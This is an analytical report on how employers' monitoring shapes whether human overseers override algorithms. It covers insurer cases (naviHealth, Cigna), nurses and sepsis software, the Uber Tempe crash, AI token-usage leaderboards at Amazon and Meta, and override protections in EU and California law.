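Most surveys of algorithmic management ask people whether their employer monitors them or whether they trust the software. Few ask whether monitoring changed what an overseer did with its output. Trust is a poor substitute, because a manager who trusts a warning and one who is afraid to cancel it will both approve it. A survey could separate them with more specific questions:

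- How many automated scores, warnings or sanctions did you review last month, and how many did you change?
- Does anyone above you see how often you change them, and has anyone commented on it?
- Think of the last one you believed was wrong. Did you change it, approve it or alter the data behind it?
- If you approved it, was this because you lacked time, expected trouble or were not sure enough?
- What happened to the last manager you know of who changed several?

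The second question matters most because it would let researchers compare managers whose employers review their overrides with managers whose employers don't. The comparison would still be imperfect, because an employer may start reviewing overrides when its managers make too many bad ones. Those managers could then override more often than others even if the reviews deter them. Asking the same managers before and after their employer introduces reviews would help.

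Managers may also be reluctant to admit that they approved a warning they thought was wrong, particularly if their employer distributed the survey. Researchers can use a list experiment to estimate how many did so without asking any individual to admit it. They show half the managers four ordinary statements about work and ask only how many are true. The other half see the same four and a fifth, "In the past year I approved an automated warning that I thought was wrong". If the first group averages 1.9 true statements and the second 2.2, about 30 per cent of managers approved such a warning.

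This privacy makes the estimates less precise. If answers typically vary by about one statement, a survey of 6,000 managers would estimate the share to within about 5 percentage points. If someone reviewed the overrides of half those managers, the estimated difference between the two halves would have a margin of error of about 10 points. The survey could therefore detect a large effect of monitoring but easily miss a small one.

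## Cases from health insurance, hospitals and self-driving tests

Managers may not admit in a survey that they approved something they thought was wrong, but former employees sometimes tell reporters, and a lawsuit can force a company to hand over its performance targets. The most detailed evidence from these sources concerns naviHealth, a company that manages care for insurers when older Americans are recovering in nursing homes. It measured staff by how closely the length of patients' stays matched an algorithm's prediction, which makes it the clearest reported case of agreement monitoring.

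### naviHealth's 1 per cent target

naviHealth works for insurers in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people. UnitedHealth Group, which owns the largest of these insurers, bought naviHealth in 2020. Its algorithm, nH Predict, compares a patient with a database of 6 million others and predicts how many days of care the patient will need. A case manager, such as a nurse or physical therapist, runs the algorithm, collects the medical records and decides whether to press for more days or recommend that payment stop. A physician makes the final decision on any denial.

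Ross and Herman (2023), in a series for the health news site STAT, obtained internal documents that set out how naviHealth assessed its case managers. Case managers had to keep patients' stays within 3 per cent of the days the algorithm predicted in 2022, and within less than 1 per cent in 2023. The limit applied to the combined stays of a case manager's patients, so ten patients with 100 predicted days between them could exceed that total by no more than one day. A presentation to staff tracked monthly results against the target.

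Averaging over many patients leaves only a little room for exceptions. One case manager had 27 patients, including a man to whom the algorithm allotted 17 days. If all 27 had the same allotment, they would have 459 days in total and a margin of less than five days. Ross and Herman mention another patient, with a prediction of 13.2 days, whose prescription for intravenous medicine ran 16 days past that. Approving those 16 days would take more than three times the margin and would even have exceeded the 3 per cent limit.

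The 2023 target also included "short stays", in which patients chose to recover at home or soon returned to hospital. If these counted in full, a patient who got worse and went back to hospital on day 5 of a predicted 17 would improve the case manager's figures by giving her 12 spare days.

naviHealth told STAT that the 1 per cent figure was based on company-wide data. It makes much more sense at that level. Suppose the algorithm is right on average, but patients typically need about a week more or less than it predicts. Over 100,000 patients these differences would almost cancel out, and a total 1 per cent too high would be a real sign of overlong stays. Over 27 patients they would not. A case manager who approved exactly the days each patient needed would still miss the target about 45 per cent of the time, purely by chance.

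### What the case managers did

Former case managers told Ross and Herman that they could be disciplined or fired for missing the target, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including this one. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload, so it is unclear whether naviHealth would have fired her over the length of her patients' stays alone. Other staff described milder pressure, saying managers asked why they had departed from the prediction and questioned whether those who did so repeatedly needed retraining.

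In 2021, employees in at least two states complained internally that physicians were cutting off payment for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor told them that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". This is direct evidence of rubber-stamping, but only by one physician, and a senior manager at naviHealth said the company was unaware of any such complaint.

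Case managers may also defer because they expect requests for more days to be refused. Lynch and two former colleagues said that most of their requests failed, which would give a case manager little reason to ask even if her employer didn't hold the extra days against her.

Appeals could have corrected some of this if naviHealth had treated the successful ones as evidence of wrongful denials. It tracked appeals by case manager, but Lynch said her supervisor complained about her high number of appeals and asked whether she was finding out why patients appealed. In another meeting, a supervisor presented figures showing that appeals had added tens of thousands of days to patients' stays. If managers treat the appeal rather than the denial as the failure, a case manager has more reason to talk patients out of appealing than to question the prediction. naviHealth said it asked about appeals to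 improve its services.

naviHealth could also limit overrides through its rules, without threatening anyone. Until November 2023, frontline reviewers could not approve rehabilitation for most people who lived permanently in nursing homes. They had to send these requests to a physician, who almost always refused them, according to one current and one former employee. naviHealth disputed that description but said it did not know its denial rates. It lifted the restrictions after what it called a standard internal review.

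There is a reasonable case for setting targets for length of stay. Nursing homes have long profited from keeping patients longer than necessary, and patients generally prefer to be at home, where they are also less likely to catch an infection. Several former naviHealth employees found the company's algorithm useful and objected only to how managers applied it. A 2022 paper by the executive in charge of naviHealth and his colleagues reported average savings of more than 20 per cent per episode of care. But some of those savings may have come from cutting days that patients needed, and the company could not cite a peer-reviewed study of the algorithm's accuracy.

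UnitedHealth said naviHealth does not use a tool to deny care or give employees incentives to do so. It said physicians make these decisions under Medicare's criteria, and that it judges staff on a wide range of factors. naviHealth said that if a case manager missed the target, supervisors would look into the reasons and would not judge her on that figure alone. The former case managers, however, remembered supervisors focusing intensely on it.

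### The lawsuit against UnitedHealth

Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports that the families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, and that the company renamed naviHealth "Home & Community Care" in 2024. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrode them, but he let two contract claims continue. Those two claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make decisions about care.

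In its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth Group argued that the performance targets of naviHealth's care coordinators, as naviHealth calls its case managers, were irrelevant. It said that coordinators could approve care but not deny it, and that the physicians who issued denials did not rely on nH Predict. It put the number of coordinators at about 2,000 and the number of physicians at about 122. It also offered documents to show that physicians' pay did not depend on how many requests they approved or denied.

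A target for coordinators could increase denials even if the physicians who review the cases earn a flat salary. A coordinator overrides the algorithm by approving more days of care than it predicted. If a target discourages her from doing so, more cases will reach a physician as possible denials, and the physician may not know that the coordinator would otherwise have approved the care.

The magistrate judge considered the coordinators' records directly relevant. The *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, March 2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents dating back to November 2017 on the evaluation, pay and discipline of the coordinators and physicians who make recommendations about this kind of care. The judge refused to extend this to the disciplinary records of every naviHealth employee, and left the question of whether nH Predict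 decides coverage for later in the case.

The same order cites a 2024 Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase can't be attributed to the targets, because UnitedHealth introduced a new contractor and a new algorithm at the same time, and the targets that Ross and Herman documented date from 2022 and 2023.

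The case was still some way from trial in the second half of 2026. In May the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until September to submit expert evidence for a class action, which would let them sue on behalf of other patients. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) shows that in August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence more than a year after the deadline. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, notes that the suit has survived a major challenge and forced the company to turn over internal information. Neither step is a finding that the algorithm, or the target attached to it, caused a wrongful denial.

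### Cigna's batches and dashboard

At Cigna, the insurer where Debby Day worked, the records were about speed. Cigna also had a program called PXDX, which let its doctors deny claims in batches. PXDX used a matching rule, not machine learning. It checked whether the diagnosis code on a claim was one that Cigna accepted for that test or procedure. Cigna automatically paid the claims that matched, and a doctor could reject the rest without opening the patients' files.

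Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*. That is about 100 hours in total. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor told the investigative newsroom ProPublica, whose reporting Becker's summarises. Public Citizen's *Pro Publica reports that health insurer Cigna doctors denied 300,000 claims* quotes the finding that a single doctor denied roughly 60,000 claims in one month. This would take 20 hours at 1.2 seconds each, or 4,000 hours at four minutes each, the time Cigna allotted for a request to approve treatment in advance. For comparison, ProPublica cites court testimony that a medical director at another insurer, Aetna, could rule on 10,000 cases in a year.

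These figures leave little doubt that the doctors were rubber-stamping. They are weaker evidence about the effect of monitoring, because the reports describe no penalty for a doctor who opened a file. A program that lets someone reject 50 claims in 10 seconds may be enough to stop people reading them. The figures also don't show how many of the denials were wrong. Some claims may have had a coding error that the patient's doctor could correct, and others may have been for tests Cigna did not have to cover.

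Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had created PXDX to speed up payment for certain routine screenings. A former official who helped design the program told ProPublica that the team thought it might fall into a legal grey area, but that Cigna's lawyers approved it.

The productivity dashboard described at the start of the report is better evidence of pressure on individual doctors. Besides the four minutes for advance approvals, it allotted two to five minutes for most drug requests and four and a half for hospital discharge decisions. Day told Rucker and Armstrong that colleagues had messaged her that they couldn't do the cases well in four minutes. Cigna put her on a performance improvement plan, and she retired in 2022 after 15 years reviewing claims, according to Newser's *Whistleblower Calls Out Health Insurer Cigna*.

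A manager said that the number of transactions a doctor completed was one factor in raises, bonuses and stock awards. Cigna said it did not tie doctors' pay to denials or to the time they spent on a case. Both statements could be literally true, but a doctor who spends less time on each case will complete more of them, so rewarding volume has much the same effect as rewarding speed.

Cigna described Day as a "disgruntled" former employee. In a reply quoted by Ethical Psychology (2024), it also said the dashboard had created "inadvertent confusion" and that it was reassessing the dashboard's use. The reporters had the spreadsheet, so Day's account doesn't rest on her word alone. But her account includes no measure of accuracy. Cigna could supply one by comparing how often appeals overturned the denials of its fastest and slowest doctors.

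### Nurses and hospital software

Some hospital nurses can't override software on their own. Healthcare Brew's *Why nurses are protesting AI* (2024) cites a Wall Street Journal report that nurses at UC Davis Medical Center in California needed a doctor's approval to question the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that predicts which patients have a dangerous reaction to infection. A 2021 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* found that the model performed substantially worse than its developer had reported, so nurses would have had good reason to question some of its alerts.

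Requiring approval to override an AI can make people defer to it even without any threat of discipline. Suppose a nurse needs 10 minutes to do what an alert requires and 15 minutes to find a doctor who will cancel it. She saves five minutes by following the alert, even when she is certain it is false.

National Nurses United, the largest union of registered nurses in the US, surveyed its members between January and March 2024 and received more than 2,300 responses, according to Advisory Board (2024). About half of the nurses said their employers used algorithms to estimate how ill patients were and how much nursing they needed. Of these nurses, 69 per cent said their own assessments differed from the algorithms'.

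Accounts differ on how many nurses could override the software. Healthcare Brew reports that 40 per cent could not override predictions about how patients would fare, and that 29 per cent could not change computer-generated data on wounds or pain. National Nurses United's *Risky Business* gives only the 29 per cent figure and applies it to the software's determinations in general. In both accounts, only a minority of nurses reported being unable to override the software.

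The union used the survey to call for an immediate pause on AI in health care, and members who were worried about AI may have been more likely to respond. The 69 per cent figure also shows only that nurses' assessments differed from the software's, not which were right. The software's estimates depend on information that nurses enter as they work, so the two might differ because a nurse on a busy ward has not yet had time to record that a patient has got worse. The nurse would probably be right, but a better algorithm would not solve the problem.

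None of these figures shows whether nurses who could override the software were afraid to. But the survey gives some reason to think an employer's reassurance might not help. Sixty per cent of the nurses did not trust their employers to put patient safety first when introducing AI, and they might also doubt a promise that overrides would not count against them.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

Employers can also supervise overseers too little. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated system was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to watch it and take over if necessary. The operator had been in charge of the car for about 19 minutes, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation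 Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates such crashes.

Uber relied heavily on the operator. According to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019), the company had switched off the car's original automatic emergency braking and did not let its own system brake immediately in an emergency. The software did not properly identify Herzberg as a pedestrian. Volvo, which made the car, ran 20 simulations, and 17 ended without a crash.

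The operator was looking at her phone throughout the trip, and documents that the NTSB released suggest she was probably streaming video, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. ETSC's *"Inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal Uber automated test vehicle crash* reports that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car hit her at 39 miles an hour, a speed at which a car travels almost 100 metres in 5.6 seconds.

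The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road and the system as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had contributed by assessing safety risks inadequately, overseeing its operators ineffectively and doing too little to prevent automation complacency, the loss of vigilance that sets in when a system usually works. It traced all three failings to an inadequate safety culture. These findings come from an official investigation, so they carry more weight than the testimony in the insurance cases, but closer supervision might not have saved Herzberg.

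The operator already had a strong reason to pay attention, since a mistake could kill someone and she would take much of the blame. But errors were rare, so on most trips nothing would happen if she looked away. The earlier effort formula describes this problem.

A company can avoid this problem by monitoring operators' attention directly, because that doesn't depend on how often the car makes a mistake. Suppose a company films its operators and reviews one shift in 20, chosen at random. An operator who watches videos on every shift has a 64 per cent chance of being caught within 20 shifts, even if the car drives perfectly. The company would be checking whether she was watching the road, not whether she agreed with the car, so she would have no reason to hesitate before braking. If the company counted her interventions against her, she might watch the road but brake too late.

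Visual Expert criticizes the NTSB for naming the operator as the probable cause and treating the company's failings as secondary, a criticism that fits Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone. If investigators put most of the blame on the operator, other companies that test automated cars have less reason to spend money on supervising their own operators.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | What the employer recorded | Reported consequences | What overseers did | Main evidence |
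|---|---|---|---|---|
| naviHealth | Days beyond the algorithm's prediction | Questions, retraining, dismissal | Some deferred and some protested | Internal documents and former staff |
| Cigna's dashboard | Cases completed, weighted by allotted time | Threat of dismissal | Day read the files, while some colleagues pasted in denials | The spreadsheet and former staff |
| Cigna's batch program | Number of denials and time spent | None reported | Denied claims without opening files | Internal records and former staff |
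| Hospital software | Not reported | Not reported | Many disagreed with it, and some could not override it | A union's survey and press reports |
| Uber's test car | Too little, according to the NTSB | None before the crash | Watched a phone | An official investigation |

Uber's failure doesn't justify naviHealth's close monitoring of its staff, because naviHealth's target didn't measure whether anyone had checked the case. A case manager could meet it without reading any medical records. Cigna's productivity score had the same flaw, and a doctor could raise hers by reading less. Uber needed to know whether its operator was watching the road, and an insurer could similarly find out whether its reviewers had opened the file. Both measures would be imperfect, because people can open a file without reading it or face the road while thinking about something else.

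These cases became public because something went wrong or somebody complained. Lynch spoke to reporters after losing her job, and the naviHealth lawsuit began with patients who had been refused care. Nobody has a reason to leak an insurer's targets if its reviewers freely override its software. The cases therefore show that such pressure exists, but not how common it is.

Suppose reporters expose three companies out of 200 for punishing overrides. Three is the average number they would expose if ten companies punished overrides and each had a 30 per cent chance of exposure, but also if 100 did and each had a 3 per cent chance.

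naviHealth managed care for insurance plans that covered more than 15 million people, about half of everyone in Medicare Advantage, so its practices would matter even if no other company shared them. But Ross and Herman spoke to only a handful of its former employees, and employees who were content with their targets had less reason to talk.

The documents the court ordered UnitedHealth to produce could help with this, because they cover coordinators in general, not only those who complained. They also go back to 2017, before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth and before the target fell from 3 to 1 per cent. Combined with records of individual cases, they could show whether coordinators who were already over the target approved fewer extra days than colleagues with similar patients who were still under it. If so, the target was probably affecting their decisions.

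## Software firms that measure how much staff use AI

naviHealth tracked how far its staff departed from an algorithm's predictions. Some software companies track how much their engineers use AI at all. They often count tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, each about four characters long.

These engineers also oversee the AI. The engineer who asked for a piece of code should read it, and a colleague usually reviews the change before it is added to the shared program. Either engineer can reject it. A token count shows that the AI produced something but not whether anybody checked it.

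### What Amazon and Meta counted

Amazon set a target for more than 80 per cent of its developers to use AI each week. In early 2026 it began tracking token use on internal leaderboards, according to the Financial Times' *Amazon staff use AI tool for unnecessary tasks to inflate usage scores*. Whole teams could see the figures at first, but Amazon later restricted access so that employees could see only their own, while managers could still see them. Amazon told staff that the figures would not count in performance evaluations. Several employees believed that managers were watching the figures anyway.

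One ranking, Kirorank, scored staff on their activity on Kiro, Amazon's AI platform for developers. Amazon closed the ranking in May and said it had never been a formal or approved tool. *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) reports that the company has since adopted a measure called "normalised deployments", which tracks engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code.

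A Meta employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", which tracked how many tokens more than 85,000 colleagues used and gave the top 250 titles such as "Token Legend". *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reports that the leaderboard closed two days after the press revealed it. Meta said it had not asked the employee to take it down. The company also had an official token dashboard for software engineers and had told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026. Impact is not the same as token use, so this expectation doesn't show that Meta put token counts into performance reviews.

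In a memo to engineers that Amazon published in October, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) called token use and tool adoption "deeply flawed" metrics. He said Amazon had used them because long-term results take time to appear and are hard to separate from other trends. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*, reports that Terkowitz still considers the metrics appropriate, "with care and judgement", when engineers think about their careers. According to Tilo, the memo does not specify whether they count in formal reviews or promotions.

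### Tokens spent to climb a ranking

Engineers use the word "tokenmaxxing" for using tokens just to raise the count. Some Amazon employees told the Financial Times that colleagues were doing this with MeshClaw, an internal tool for creating AI agents, by giving the agents unnecessary work. Those accounts are second-hand, but another Amazon employee admitted to the news site 404 Media that they had gamed Kirorank. According to Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard*, this employee, who called it "the most fun I've had at work", did it after hearing in a performance review that they were not using AI enough.

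Amazon's promise about evaluations could still be literally true, because a manager can mention low AI use in a review without letting it affect the rating. But an employee who hears such a remark has good reason to doubt the promise. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* includes a similar first-person account from a Microsoft engineer who padded their AI use to avoid looking like a low user.

These accounts are anecdotes from mostly anonymous people, and they can't show how common the practice was. Amazon's response is better evidence that it happened. A senior vice-president asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI", and the company warned in the October memo that tokenmaxxing conflicts with its principle of frugality.

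Very high counts can also be legitimate. Meta's top user used 281 billion tokens in 30 days, which Munis calculates could have cost more than $1.4 million. At four characters per token, that is over a trillion characters. A person reading 1,000 characters a minute would need more than 2,000 years to read them, so a token count has little to do with how much a person has read. Agents may also read the same files many times, so an employer can't tell from the total how much new code they wrote or whether the work was useful.

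This kind of gaming does not necessarily weaken oversight. An agent that summarises documents nobody wants wastes money but puts no faulty code into a product. The risk is greater when the agent can act, as MeshClaw could by starting code deployments. One Amazon employee told the Financial Times that MeshClaw's default security settings "terrified" them.

### Why employers track AI use

Gil Luria, a technology analyst quoted in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026), argues that people may not learn a new tool unless they have a reason to try it. But he also expects people to use more of anything that brings them rewards. IBM's *What is tokenmaxxing?* adds that widespread experimentation can help a company discover valuable uses for AI that its managers would not have thought of. Even an engineer who spends a week on pointless prompts might learn something about prompting.

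Companies also need some record of AI use to know what they are spending and to set sensible caps. Osmonbekov cites a report that an unnamed company accidentally spent $500 million on Anthropic's Claude in a month because it had not limited its employees' use. By June 2026, Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping staff use of AI, according to *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026).

The figures can also help managers compare staff more fairly than by praising whoever talks most about AI. Terkowitz advises managers to look at the 10% of users who use AI least to find out why it isn't helping them, and at the heaviest users to see whether their results have grown to match. He also reports that the metrics correlate well with the results Amazon cares about. But the best engineers may have adopted AI first, and if "results" includes the number of code changes, a correlation is almost inevitable because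 AI makes code changes quicker to produce.

In a memo, Amazon tells engineers that if AI doesn't benefit their work, this is "a finding, not a failing", and asks them to document why. This safeguards engineers who reject AI for a good reason. But Neely (2026), in *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)*, points out that in the same memo Amazon has managers look for low adopters and warns that people who don't adopt AI are falling behind. An engineer who reports that the tool didn't help may therefore appear on the list of people to investigate. Being on the list does no harm if the manager accepts the explanation, but engineers who expect the manager to see it as resistance will probably keep using the tool and stop reporting its faults.

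### From more code to less checking

Measuring how much engineers use AI could weaken their review of AI-generated code. A usage target leads engineers to generate more code with AI, and if the time for checking stays the same, each change gets less of it. Managers may also interpret an engineer's rejection of AI-generated code as reluctance to use AI.

The increase in code can be large. Clare Liguori of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, said in a talk that internal pilots of a newer way of working with agents were beginning to report a median productivity gain of 4.5 times, according to a summary by the conference's organiser (AI Engineer, 2026). A team with ten hours a week to review 20 changes can spend half an hour on each. If it produced 4.5 times as many changes of the same size, it would have less than seven minutes for each of the 90, and would need 45 hours to keep spending half an hour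 on each.

According to the summary of Liguori's talk, running several agents at once makes review more demanding, especially for less experienced reviewers. Harvey (2026) also treats code review as a bottleneck in *AI is an Amplifier*, a talk on research into software teams. The chief executive of the e-commerce firm Shopify had told staff that embracing AI was a baseline expectation. In September 2026 he complained of "slop grenades", AI-generated emails and code that leave colleagues with more to review.

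Review time doesn't always stay the same, though. Engineers in TechSpot's *Amazon engineers say AI has turned coding into an assembly line* describe reviewing AI code as most of their job, which suggests that some teams have moved time from writing to checking. A firm could also have too much code to review without measuring anyone's AI use, because the tools are good. Monitoring makes the problem worse only if it leads people to generate code they otherwise wouldn't have, or makes them less willing to reject AI code.

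Whether they become less willing depends on what the employer counts. Consider an engineer who finds a fault in code that an AI has written for her:

| What the employer counts | If she asks the AI to try again | If she writes the code by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Her count rises | Her count stops rising |
| Whether she used AI this week | No change | No change |
| AI code she accepts or puts into use | Her count rises only if she accepts a later version | Her count stays lower |

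Measuring AI use by token count doesn't in itself penalise engineers for rejecting AI output. An engineer who sends the code back five times uses more tokens, so she looks more enthusiastic about AI than a colleague who accepts the first version unread. She looks like a low adopter only if she stops using the tool.

The pressure to defer to AI is greatest when only accepted code counts. Amazon's switch from counting raw tokens to counting normalised deployments should make the measure harder to game, since an agent running pointless tasks deploys nothing useful. But if Amazon treats code as useful once it reaches customers, the new measure could be worse for oversight, because it could give engineers more reason to let AI code through. Engineers would have a reason to check the code if faults discovered later reduced the count.

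When a firm caps spending on AI, an engineer close to her limit has a reason not to ask the AI to try again, because another attempt uses tokens she may need later. She might write the code herself instead, or accept a version she has doubts about.

The colleague who reviews her code faces different incentives. Terkowitz lists the number of reviews among the throughput measures that Amazon has used. Like Cigna's count of completed cases, this measure rewards finishing a review whether or not the reviewer has read the code. If a firm tracked both tokens and reviews, both figures could rise while reviewers gave each change less attention.

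### Outages and human sign-off at Amazon

In mid-December 2025, an AWS system was interrupted for 13 hours. According to GeekWire, four people told the Financial Times that the incident involved Kiro, but Amazon disputed that its AI tools were to blame. A commentary in the newsletter Last Week in AWS describes the proposed remedy as mandatory peer review for AI-generated changes to live systems, and objects that Amazon had been laying off the people who would have to do the reviews.

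Several outages then hit Amazon's shopping site in early March 2026. An internal briefing mentioned a "trend of incidents" linked partly to "Gen-AI assisted changes", according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. Fortune (2026) adds that someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting, and that the Financial Times saw both versions. The Financial Times also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer to approve their AI-assisted changes.

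Amazon denied this. It said that it had introduced no new approval requirements, that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon attributed the outage to systems that let a user error spread too far.

Even in Amazon's version, an engineer accepted bad advice from an AI, but nothing in the reports suggests that a usage target was the reason. People also follow bad advice from software in laboratory experiments, and an engineer dealing with an unfamiliar system might have trusted the wiki page just as readily.

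If a firm did require senior sign-off, the senior engineers would need time for it. An engineer who approved changes for eight colleagues, each making ten AI-assisted changes a week, would need 20 hours a week to spend 15 minutes on each change. If her employer still expected her to write as much code as before, she would have a strong reason to approve changes without reading them.

### Approval without an employer watching

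Engineers might approve AI code too readily even if nobody counted their tokens. Many coding agents ask permission before they run a command or change a file. Most requests are harmless, so even a hobbyist working alone can get into the habit of pressing "yes". Participants in the picture task had no manager, and they also deferred to the AI about half the time when they received standard pay.

A high approval rate at a company that tracks AI use is weak evidence that the tracking makes staff defer to AI. Suppose programmers approve 95 per cent of an agent's requests on their own projects and 97 per cent at a monitored job. If the requests are similar, monitoring can explain at most the extra two percentage points, because programmers approve 95 per cent without it, whether from habit, fatigue or sound judgement. Even those two points may have another cause, such as a deadline.

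A code repository records who approved a change and when, but not whether they read it. A reviewer who approves 500 lines after 40 seconds almost certainly hasn't read them, but one who approves them after an hour may have spent that time in a meeting. The number of comments helps a little, although a reviewer who knows her employer counts them can easily add a few.

No study appears to link monitoring of AI use to worse review of AI-written code. The reports from Amazon, Meta and Microsoft support a narrower claim, that some people use AI just to raise their numbers when their use is counted. Usage targets could plausibly also lead reviewers to miss faults, but this is untested.

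Software firms already keep detailed records of code changes, so they could test more easily than most employers whether measuring AI use makes staff less willing to reject its output. A company could hide token counts from the managers of some randomly chosen teams, tell those teams it had done so, and leave the other teams' counts visible. It could then plant a few harmless faults in AI-written changes and compare how many each group's reviewers caught. If the teams with hidden counts caught more faults while producing as much code, visible counts probably made reviewers less willing to reject AI-written changes. If they caught more but produced less code, they may only have had more time to read each change.

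## Legal protections and workplace designs for people who override

Amazon told its engineers that their token counts would not affect their evaluations, but several did not believe it. A law or union contract can make such a promise enforceable. But it will make an overseer more willing to override only if it changes at least one of three quantities in the earlier model: the burden of any override (*k*), the blame for a mistaken override (*V*), or the blame for accepting a wrong answer (*F*). Many rules give overseers the authority to override but change none of these quantities.

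### Job protection on digital platforms

Article 10(2) of the European Union's Platform Work Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, 2024) requires companies such as ride-hailing and delivery platforms to give the people who oversee their automated systems the competence, training and authority to do so, "including for overriding automated decisions". It also protects these overseers from dismissal, discipline and "other adverse treatment" for exercising their functions.

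This should lower both *V* and *k*. With *F* at 4, *V* at 10 and *k* at 2, a reviewer overrides only when she thinks the system is at least 86 per cent likely to be wrong. If the protection cut *V* to 5 and *k* to 0.5, which is little more than the paperwork, that threshold would fall to 61 per cent.

The article covers few of the overseers described so far. It applies to platforms that use automated systems to organise paid work for customers, and to the staff who oversee those systems. An employee who reviews suspected fraud by Uber drivers has this protection, but a case manager at an insurer or a supervisor at a child abuse hotline does not.

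Even a protected overseer may struggle to prove why she lost her job. If a platform dismisses a driver who has used his rights under the directive, he only has to establish facts that suggest a connection, and the platform must then prove that it had another reason. The rule covers people who perform platform work, which normally excludes the office employee who reviews decisions about them. She would have to rely on her country's ordinary employment law. Amber Lynch's dismissal from naviHealth shows how hard it could be to prove the reason, because she had missed paperwork deadlines as well as the algorithm-based target.

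Job protection also does not give an overseer more time. The European Union requires platforms to provide "sufficient human resources" for oversight but sets no number. Suppose software proposes 3,000 account suspensions a week and a proper check takes 20 minutes. The platform would need 25 people working 40 hours each. If it employed only five, they would have four minutes per case and would approve most of the suspensions even if no manager threatened them.

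A platform might also dismiss a reviewer for being slow, which is not formally a penalty for overriding. The protection applies to reviewers "where they exercise their functions", so a court could decide that this includes taking the time a proper check needs. A court is unlikely to protect a reviewer who never opens the files, since she is not exercising her function.

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) reported in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so. About half of the other 24 countries were debating legislation, and eight, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. A directive generally does not bind a private company until a country puts it into national law, so most platform overseers in the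 EU probably can't use Article 10(2) against their employers yet.

The delay also affects the workers whose cases overseers review. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, in which nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those deactivated were later cleared of wrongdoing. An overseer with enough time and no fear of discipline might have stopped some of these deactivations before the workers lost any income.

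### The AI Act's oversight duties

The EU's AI Act covers many more overseers than the directive, including people who use high-risk systems in recruitment, staff evaluation and decisions about public benefits. Article 14 requires the makers of these systems to design them so that a person can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse their output. Article 26 requires organisations that use them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for most of the uses discussed here.

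Neither article protects the overseer's job. An employer could give a manager a button for cancelling automated warnings, train her to use it, and still mark her down for using it too often. She could argue that this denies her real authority or support, but the Act gives her no express right to challenge a bad appraisal on that ground. The Act does extend the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report breaches. This may help an overseer who reports her employer, but she isn't reporting a breach when she routinely cancels warnings as part of her job.

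### What California requires a reviewer to check

California's SB 947, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027. It bans employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If an employer relies "primarily" on such a system, a human must corroborate the decision. If the human can't corroborate it, or concludes that the system's output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output.

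Summaries of the law disagree about what counts as corroboration. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) advises employers that the reviewer will need to look at supervisors' evaluations, personnel files, work product, peer reviews and witness interviews. The enacted text, which appears in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), requires less. It lets the reviewer use the data that the system collected or used to produce its output "or other relevant corroborating or supporting information". Evaluations, files and interviews are listed only as examples of that other information, so the reviewer may rely on the system's own data alone.

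An earlier draft of the bill was stricter. *SB 947* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the June version, describes a duty to conduct "an independent investigation". Legislators removed that duty before the final vote.

The difference between corroboration and an independent investigation matters when the data are misleading. The Amazon worker's rate fell to 164 items an hour, against a target of about 175. A reviewer could confirm that figure from the scanner records, and this would probably count as corroboration, but she would not learn why his rate fell. An independent investigation would at least have required her to ask whether the scanner had failed or a blocked aisle had held him up.

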